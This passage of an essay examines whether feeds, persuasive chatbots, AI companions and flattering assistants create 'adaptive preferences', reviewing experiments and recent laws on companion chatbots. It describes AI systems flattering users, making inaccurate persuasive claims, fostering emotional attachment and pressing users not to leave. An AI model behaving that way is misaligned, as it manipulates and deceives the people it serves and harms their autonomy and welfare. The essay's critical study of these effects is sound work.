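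The model is theoretical, and it treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is disputable. It also assumes that any given content stays equally moreish over time. If months of watching made the same videos harder to resist, exposure would have created part of the impulse, and the distinction between old and new wants would be less clear.

Some older evidence fits the model. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm showed users with those in a reverse-chronological timeline, and asked users about individual tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. But the algorithm did not give users what they said they wanted to see, particularly in politics. It also showed them more emotionally charged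 content than their stated preferences or their choices of whom to follow would predict.

If the algorithm had given people a taste for such tweets, more people would probably have said they wanted them. But the comparison cannot show how anyone's preferences developed, and it concerns a version of the platform that no longer exists. According to the study, ranking tweets by what users say they want could also show them more content that reinforces their existing beliefs. Asking people what they want therefore avoids the problem of impulses, but the answers may not be a good guide to anything else.

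### Feeds and political priorities

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on whether a feed changes people. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user does not follow and reorders the rest. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

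The main sample had 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Because the researchers assigned feeds at random, they could study the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed scored 4.7 percentage points higher than those who stayed on the chronological feed on a measure of how much they prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect. Their party allegiance did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests political identities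 may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

Policy priorities are fairly close to wants, since they concern what people would like the government to work on. Opinions of Zelensky are less close to wants. Even a change in priorities may come from a change in belief. For example, someone who sees more posts about crime may rank it higher only because they now think crime is more common.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, which Gauthier and colleagues take as a sign that the algorithm's effects last. They found that people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while people who switched it off kept following the same accounts, which would still fill a chronological feed.

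This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The people who switched it off were already using it, and the researchers do not know what their views were before they started. Their views may have stayed the same because the algorithm had a lasting effect, or because it never had much effect. Gauthier and colleagues control for age, education and other characteristics, but acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways they could not measure, such as how much control people like to have over what they see.

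Even if the effects last, this would not show that a want outlasted the exposure, because switching the algorithm off would remove only part of the exposure. People would still see posts from accounts they had followed while it was on. After seven weeks with the algorithm on, people's chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

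The new follows are perhaps the study's best evidence that people wanted something different, because following an account is a choice about what to read in future. Among people who started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see which accounts they followed, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. But people who would always have enjoyed these accounts may have only just discovered that they existed.

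The experiment has other limits. It had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. The results come from one platform in 2023, and the algorithm may work differently now. The political effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, so the algorithm may have strengthened leanings they already had.

Other experiments from before 2025 are less informative about wants. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), participants used their normal feed for three days. For the next seven, researchers moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up some people's feeds and down others'. This affected how people felt about the other party, but disliking a party is not the same as wanting something. The surveys also took place only during that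 week and at its end, so they don't show whether the effect lasted.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared a week on the algorithmic timeline with a week on the chronological one, and found that the choice of timeline affected people's behaviour more than their attitudes. The inconsistent-preferences model predicts this, but a week may also be too short for attitudes to change.

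Experiments on politics are only indirect evidence about the ordinary feed viewer's want, which is a taste for a kind of entertainment. The Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues is about entertainment, but it measured what people watched while they were seeing the recommendations. To test whether recommendations also change tastes, Netflix could give two groups different recommenders for a year, then show both the same unpersonalised menu and see whether they still chose differently.

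### Persuasion and how long it lasts

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, partly because researchers have gone back to participants months later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

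In the first two experiments, AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and random members of the public by 4.7. Letting the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place did not significantly improve their results. In the third experiment, professional canvassers raised agreement by 6.9 points, again less than AI.

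These effects are large for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Among people who initially opposed a proposal and then talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it. So the persuaded voter is a realistic case, at least on the day of the conversation.

But the way the AI persuaded people suggests that it mostly changed their beliefs. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders, human or AI, that made more claims also changed people's views more. Someone who hears many claims in favour of a housing policy may still want what they wanted before, such as cheaper homes, but now think the policy would provide them.

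Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling when their partner had made things up. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses voters' stated wants to decide policy, but we can describe it as misinformation without supposing that anyone has a new desire.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting 2,888 people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI, a professional canvasser or a control chatbot. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years.

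Giving away money is better evidence of a desire than a number on a scale, because it costs something, but it is still not very good evidence of a new desire. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, so people who already cared about children in need may simply have learned that a small gift could help. Participants also reported that the AI drew them into progressively larger commitments more than the canvassers did, so some may have given because they felt they had already half agreed. The money was also a bonus from the study, which may be easier to give away than savings.

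In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

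About a seventh of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, which makes it hard to dismiss the original result as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But if the persuaded voter is typical, much of their enthusiasm would probably fade before a government could pass the policy.

One conversation is limited exposure, however. Many people now talk to a chatbot every day, and the chatbot could return to the same subject whenever it came up. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the long-term effects may depend on how often people talk to AI, which their experiments did not vary. Their participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to the conversation, while people who come across a persuasive chatbot in ordinary life could leave.

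### Wanting and liking an AI companion

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which means taking pleasure in it, and wanting it, which means being driven to seek it out or continue with it. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction may want something more while enjoying it less. An AI companion that had this effect would resemble Parfit's drug, since satisfying the desire would give the person little or nothing.

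In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether wanting and liking diverge in this way. They adjusted the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, a freely available language model, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions made jokes, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in a relationship with the user.

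They then assigned these versions at random to 2,028 British adults, who talked to theirs for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional topics and others discussed politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation at the start of the month and answered questions again at the end.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the warm versions a little less engaging and the cold ones more so.

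The researchers measured attachment mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended, which they also treated as a sign of wanting. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by around 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. After four weeks, people who had used a warm version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their initial answers. Among people who had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later.

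This is probably the best evidence so far that an AI system can cultivate a want. The researchers randomly varied the system's warmth, and the effect on intentions appeared after repeated use but not after a single conversation. That counts somewhat against discovery, because one conversation should be enough for someone to find out that they enjoy talking to a friendly machine. The result is also relevant to the companion user, whose desire for the companion grew with use.

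There are still other ways to read it. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad that something is ending without wanting to start it again. People may also go back to a companion out of guilt. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reports that some Replika users feel guilt and shame about "abandoning" their companion if they delete it or stop logging in. A company's usage data would not distinguish users who return out of guilt from those who look forward to the conversation.

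A change in belief could also explain part of the result. People who used the warm versions came to see the model as much more like a friend and less like a tool (by about 14 points), and became slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. Someone who has always wanted more friends, and now thinks a chatbot can be one, has a new reason to use it without having a new basic desire.

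At the end of the month, people still found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, so it would also be an exaggeration to say that they wanted something they no longer liked. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting their AI more while liking it less, but ratings vary from week to week, so some people would fall into this group by chance.

The comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who also used the warm version to discuss personal topics. The effect is modest, but it could matter for products with millions of users.

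The month of conversations with a warm version of the AI did not detectably improve people's emotional or social health. This suggests the resulting want was a poor guide to what was good for them, but it doesn't make the want inconsistent with basic flourishing, as Khader's definition of an adaptive preference would require.

Wanting and liking both peaked at half the maximum warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the median AI model released in 2025 was a little over a quarter of the way up the warmth scale, so ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the level that creates the most attachment.

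The main limit is that the final measurement came at the end of the four weeks, so nobody yet knows whether the stronger interest in AI companionship would have survived a month without it. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, Shi and colleagues found a fall in the share of people who would choose a human to talk to about personal issues, and nobody yet knows whether that would have lasted either. Another limit is that Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general population, and people who seek out a companion app may respond more strongly.

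### Assistants that flatter their users

A general-purpose assistant can make people want to come back even if it doesn't act like a friend. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on assistants that flatter and agree with their users, one with hypothetical chats and one with live chats. In both, people who received sycophantic responses rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

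They also had more trust in the assistant's abilities and integrity. Their wish to return may therefore come from a mistaken opinion of the advice, since people would go back to an adviser they thought was wise and honest. The influence looks covert in Colburn's sense, because few people would sincerely say they value an adviser for agreeing with whatever they say. But the evidence is an intention they stated after using the assistant, and people do not always do what they intend.

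*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary use of Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations without reading them individually. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that an exchange might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values.

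The most common kind of severe case, which concerned false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Milder cases were more frequent when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner was manipulating them, and the assistant gave a confident verdict.

These conversations could plausibly change what someone wants, for example by persuading them to leave a partner. But Sharma and colleagues found no evidence in this sample that a user had adopted a value judgment that was not their own. They note that this doesn't prove it never happens, since their method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

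They also examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than of conversations in general. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, possibly because they did not realise it was false. It was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgment, and many of these users expressed regret.

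Some users sent romantic messages that the assistant had written for them, then came back regretting it and said "it wasn't me". They evidently still had their earlier sense of who they were and what they wanted, because they used it to judge what they had done. Sending the messages therefore looks more like acting on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' account of the impulsive self, than acting on a newly formed desire. In most of the worrying conversations, users had also asked for the validation or instructions themselves, so the assistant was at least partly satisfying a want they already had.

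Repeated use could still strengthen that want. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, as one would expect if using assistants made people rely more on their verdicts. But the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, and Sharma and colleagues do not think they can tell from their data which explanation is right.

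The ratings also have limits. Users choose whether to leave one, and each rating applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person's wants over time.

### What the studies show for each route

None of these studies tracks a want from when it forms until well after the exposure ends. The companion trial comes closest to showing that a want formed, and the persuasion experiments provide the best evidence on how long a change lasts.

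| Route | What changed | What remained later | Main explanation other than a new want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds | People who switched on X's algorithm gave more priority to conservative issues and followed more conservative accounts | Unclear, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again | Changed beliefs, or discovering accounts they would always have liked |
| Persuasion | AI raised agreement with policies by about 14 points and donations by about 21 pence in the pound | About 2 points of agreement after roughly ten months, and no detectable effect on giving after four and a half | Changed beliefs |
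| Tailored companions | Four weeks with a warm AI increased sadness at parting and interest in future AI companionship | Unknown after four weeks of use; no detectable effect on interest a month after a single conversation | Seeing the AI as a friend, or sadness about an ending |
| Flattering assistants | People rated themselves 13% more likely to use the assistant again | Unknown, since this was a stated intention | Misplaced trust, or an existing wish for approval |

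## What is gained and lost by widening the concept

The strict reading and its three rivals agree about the resigned worker but disagree about most of the AI cases. The table adds a fifth person, the happy listener, who first heard West African guitar music when a recommender played it for her and now loves it.

| | Strict reading | Welfare (Khader) | Covert influence (Colburn) | Injustice (Enoch) |
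|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned worker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone owed him schooling |
| Feed viewer | No | Only if the watching damages something basic, such as health, and the feed counts as a bad condition | Probably not, unless something like the timed alerts explains it | Only if the company also wronged the viewer |
| Persuaded voter | No, unless the chatbot made the policy seem inevitable | No | Only if the chatbot relied on something like the hidden profile | Only if the company lied or misused private data |
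| Companion user | No | Probably, if the app counts as a bad condition | Yes, if the user blames friends for a change the companion caused | Only if someone wronged the user |
| Happy listener | No | No | No, if she would gladly say how she came to like it | No |

A "yes" in the last two columns means the want has the defect Colburn or Enoch describes, whether or not they would call it adaptive.

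The strict reading excludes the feed viewer's desire because no option was missing, but on the wider accounts the answer depends on whether the watching does harm or how the company encouraged it. Khader's definition excludes the persuaded voter's desire because wanting a policy seldom harms the person who wants it, while for Colburn and Enoch it matters how the chatbot won the voter over. The strict reading also excludes the companion user's desire, because the user still has friends to call. Khader could include it because of the lost friendships, and Colburn could include it because it rests on a mistaken opinion of friends.

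A definition is too broad if it makes the happy listener's taste suspect, and none of the four does as long as she understands where the taste came from. But under every definition except the strict one, the other AI cases depend on facts that a company's usage data would not contain, such as what the viewer believes about the alerts.

### What critics of AI products would gain

Companies can defend a feed or a companion app by pointing out that people like it. Critics can draw on the literature on adaptive preferences to reply that users' satisfaction can be weak evidence that a product is good for them, even when the users are sensible and sincere. This is a better reply than calling users foolish, which will not persuade many of them.

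Begon makes this reply more precise by separating two roles that preferences play in many theories of justice. Preferences help determine what everyone is entitled to, and whether a particular person who goes without something has given it up voluntarily. Suppose a city asks its teenagers whether to keep the youth clubs open, and many who have relied on AI companions since childhood say that the clubs don't matter. By Begon's standard, the city should not let those who have never had much company decide that company is unimportant, nor should it assume that a teenager who stays at home has turned the club down.

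The concept also directs attention to people's conditions and away from their supposed faults. One of Begon's examples is a person with a mobility impairment who can afford to adapt their home or to pay for leisure activities, but not both. Choosing the home doesn't show that they undervalue leisure or reason badly. People who watch algorithmic feeds are often told they need more self-control. Someone looking at their conditions would instead examine how the feed ranks content, which one company can change for millions of people at once.

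Widening the concept also gives researchers a reason to ask users what they would choose if things were different. Begon thinks the answers can be reliable even when people's actual choices are not. A disabled student may avoid universities that treat disabled people badly but still want to attend one that didn't. Researchers could ask someone with an AI companion whether they would go to a weekly dinner with people who were glad to see them. If they say yes, they still want company and only their behaviour has adapted. A no is harder to interpret because it could reflect either a settled taste for solitude or a very thorough adaptation, and researchers would need a trial to tell these apart.

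### What the concept would lose

The concept mattered in development work because it supported a claim about what people were owed. The village women had a right to clean water even though they did not complain about lacking it. According to Begon, Terlazzo has proposed that an account of adaptive preferences should be a tool against marginalisation and oppression, and should exclude preferences unrelated to that aim. It is not obvious that such an account would cover an adult with a phone and too many videos to watch.

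If the concept covers both the viewer and the village women, then calling a preference adaptive no longer implies that anyone owes the person anything. Begon solves this by keeping two labels. She says that a deaf person might prefer not to hear music, and also prefer not to take part in politics, because of influences they would reject if they knew about them. Both preferences could be bad guides to the person's welfare, but only the one about politics concerns justice, assuming the person has other kinds of aesthetic experience. Similarly, the ordinary feed viewer's want might be a bad guide to their welfare without giving them a claim against anyone, but the twenty-year-old who grew up with a companion and never had a close friend might have such a claim.

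Begon adds that the boundary can move. Governments may once have thought that access to leisure and the arts was not their responsibility, and they may come to recognise other entitlements. Someone could argue that people are entitled to surroundings where they can concentrate on one thing for an hour. That might be right, but calling the viewer's want adaptive does not establish such an entitlement.

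A very loose version of the concept would also fail to distinguish learning from damage. If a want counted as adaptive whenever the same system created and satisfied it, as in Galbraith's dependence effect, the happy listener would have an adaptive preference. The more careful versions exclude her but are still hard to apply to people whose values have changed a good deal.

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses this difficulty as a design problem. Lang imagines a personal AI adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. In one example, the user asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. Suppose this user once hoped to become a vegetarian but has lately been eating meat. If the adviser always adopts the user's latest hopes, it may treat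 a temporary lapse as a change of mind, but if it keeps the original hopes, it may fail to recognize that the user no longer wants to be a vegetarian.

Lang proposes that the adviser should raise the discrepancy and reason about it with the user, and that more radical changes should need stronger justification. He hopes this will protect people from "value hijacking". This seems a sensible way to separate the cases, because the happy listener could easily say what she hears in the music, while the companion user might struggle to explain why old friends had become so tiresome. But a companion app that had changed the user's standards could also have supplied reasons for finding those friends tiresome, so it would be safer for someone other than the app to ask the questions.

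Widening the concept would also increase the number of people whose word outsiders feel able to dismiss. Khader worried about this for poor women, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has raised the same concern about disabled people. Growing evidence suggests that disabled people rate their own welfare about as highly as other people do, which many non-disabled people find so surprising that they look for a reason to discount it. Begon quotes Barnes's warning that misapplied models of adaptive preference "can simply entrench pre-existing biases". Critics could easily make the same mistake about people who use AI companions. Begon mentions that autistic people may question whether certain kinds of social interaction are as essential as others assume. Someone with that view might value an AI companion for reasons that a critic with a busy social life would miss. Begon replies that being unreliable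 about one matter doesn't make a person unreliable about the rest. This makes the diagnosis less insulting, but it can still be wrong and harm the user.

### Whether the same remedy would help

Begon's account suggests that opening a school may not be enough to help the resigned worker. He would enrol if he had only been making the best of a bad situation, but he has stopped wanting an education and may think that schools are not for people like him. Begon thinks that people in this position also need help to see why an option might be valuable and to see themselves as able to take it up. The programme in Andhra Pradesh seems to have worked partly by giving this kind of help.

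The feed viewer can already read, see friends or sleep instead of watching. Another video app would add an option and perhaps another hour of watching. If the viewer regrets most evenings spent on the feed, the company could change what the recommender maximises. A viewer who can no longer tell whether they enjoy the videos might learn more from a month's break. Someone who has already decided to leave needs to be able to close their account by asking once.

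A break might also help the user of an AI companion discover whether they miss their friends, but it could be cruel to somebody who has no friends to go back to. The happy listener needs no remedy, while the persuaded voter needs to hear what the chatbot left out. The student who gave up on a social life outside TikTok can't get one by being the only person to leave, so the remedy has to involve the whole group.

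Calling all these cases adaptive preferences could hide the differences between them. In the fable, the obvious remedy is to give the fox some grapes, and a regulator who applied the same reasoning to feeds might require platforms to offer more choice. That would help the folk listener, who believed that the music she loved had disappeared, but probably not the person who watches until four in the morning.

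One name can reasonably cover problems that need different remedies. Doctors diagnose anaemia in patients who lack iron and in patients who are bleeding, then find the cause before treating it. "Adaptive preference" could work similarly if it meant only that satisfying the preference is poor evidence of benefit. But Elster and Khader meant much more than that by the term, and "unreliable preference" would be a clearer name for this wider concept.

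### The concepts that current rules use

Lawmakers have started to regulate some of these products without relying on the concept of adaptive preference. They have mostly written rules about what companies do, so they don't have to decide whose wants are genuine.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

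Much of this resembles the covert-influence account. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which reproduces the part of the Act's preamble about manipulation, mentions sounds and images that people cannot perceive, like the single frames in Crisp's cinema, and describes the problem as one of autonomy and free choice. But the requirement of significant harm adds a condition about welfare. Flashing pictures of ice-cream would probably not meet it, even though Colburn would call the influence covert.

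According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulative AI was first proposed only for systems intended to modify behaviour, and the final text also covers those that merely have this effect. This matters for engagement optimization, which can alter behaviour without anyone intending it. But a company could still argue that it had not used a "purposefully manipulative" technique if nobody there had chosen one. The ban is also worded in terms of decisions, so it fits a user who buys something under pressure better than one whose interest in other people fades over a year through no single decision.

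American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which it defines as those that make the chatbot start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Its examples include:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support
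- excessive praise meant to create attachment
- pretending to feel lonely or abandoned when the user tries to leave
- output designed to isolate the user from family or friends.

The last of these is very close to the companion user's case, but the whole list protects only minors, and only if the company knows that the user is a minor or directs the product at minors. Adults get a notice that the chatbot is not human, at the start and at least every three hours. The companion user already knows that, so the notice would give them no new information. It would also fail Colburn's disclosure test, since it doesn't disclose how the chatbot has influenced them.

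The Washington law comes closest to judging wants when it mentions "inappropriate emotional dependence". Deciding which kinds of dependence are appropriate requires a small theory of the good, as Khader's definition does. Lawmakers may find such a theory easier to supply for children, whose parents and teachers already make these judgments. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) reports that the governor signed the bill in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon has a similar law, and Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that both states restrict these techniques more than California does.

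According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the state's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. That would have come close to regulating the objective. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as enacted, has no such clause. It requires companies to say that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break.

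China's rules on human-like AI services place more weight on users' ability to leave. The country's internet regulator and four other agencies published them on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and they took effect on 15 July. Article 19 requires companies to give users a convenient way to exit, as Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* explains. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the increasingly prominent risks of these services. A convenient exit does little to help the companion user, who doesn't want to leave.

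These rules have practical advantages over a law about adaptive preferences. A court doesn't have to examine how a child's wants developed to establish that a chatbot begged the child not to log off, and it doesn't have to tell any adult that they are wrong about their own life. But enforcement often depends on someone noticing an injury. California's law lets injured people sue, but a contented user is unlikely to look for a lawyer. Even if no statute mentions it, the literature on adaptive preferences explains why a regulator should not treat a lack of complaints as proof that a product is harmless.

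### Judging the path instead of the want

*Constructive Alignment*, the 2026 paper by Kanwal and Tran, offers an alternative to classifying wants. They take it for granted that AI systems will change what people want, and ask which changes over time a system may bring about. They divide a person's preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and abstract values. They then propose five limits on a system that is trying to improve someone's well-being:

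- It should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should not end up regretting the path they took.
- It should not move their preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not add to the factual errors behind their preferences.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Under this approach, one can object to a series of changes even if each new want looks harmless. For example, a person with close friends might come to prefer an AI companion by small steps, and each new want might be acceptable under any of the four accounts when it appears. Kanwal and Tran would compare where the person ends up with where they would probably have been otherwise. The limit on conflict also applies to a viewer who still thinks of themselves as a reader but watches videos every night. A company could apply all five limits while designing a product, before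 there were any wants to diagnose.

Their model also separates what the algorithm does from how its designers present it. For example, a recommender chooses the next video, but the designers decide that it will play automatically. If autoplay is causing the trouble, retraining the recommender might do little good. Calling the resulting desire an "adaptive preference" does not help determine whether the algorithm or its presentation is responsible.

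The limit on influence shows how difficult the details are. At each time t, Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those they would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They then set two limits:

Gap(0) + Gap(1) + … + Gap(T) ≤ B

Gap(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is a budget for the whole period. Suppose the happy listener's new love of guitar music moves her tastes one unit from where they would have been. After twelve months, this has used 12 units of the budget. Another listener's obsession with conspiracy podcasts moves his tastes six units, but he is back to normal after two months, so it also uses 12 units. Her love of guitar music will keep using up the budget for as long as it lasts.

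The second limit would separate them if δ were less than six. Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any time, so a slow change would eventually exceed it too. Neither formula accounts for whether the change was good for the person, although Kanwal and Tran say they are especially concerned about shifts that leave people worse off.

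The other limits also have gaps. Kanwal and Tran judge regret by the preferences a person has at the end, so a companion user who is glad to have lost interest in friends would pass. Judging regret over a longer period, which they mention as an alternative, would help if the gladness wore off. A system could also reduce the conflict between layers by persuading the viewer to stop caring about books, which is not much better than what happened to the fox. The limit on factual errors looks more dependable. It would cover the folk listener and the user who wrongly believes that nobody would put up with them. Kanwal and Tran also report that, in their earlier research, correcting students' mistaken beliefs changed their educational preferences.

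The resigned worker is the hardest case for this approach. His wants are stable, they don't conflict, and no AI system has influenced them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention is not enough when their preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They also say the right baseline depends on the setting, and for an educational system it might be a human tutor. A chatbot that told the women in Andhra Pradesh about clean water would influence them a lot compared with leaving them alone, but hardly at all compared with the government programme. To choose between these baselines, one has to decide which conditions are good for forming wants, which Khader's definition also requires.
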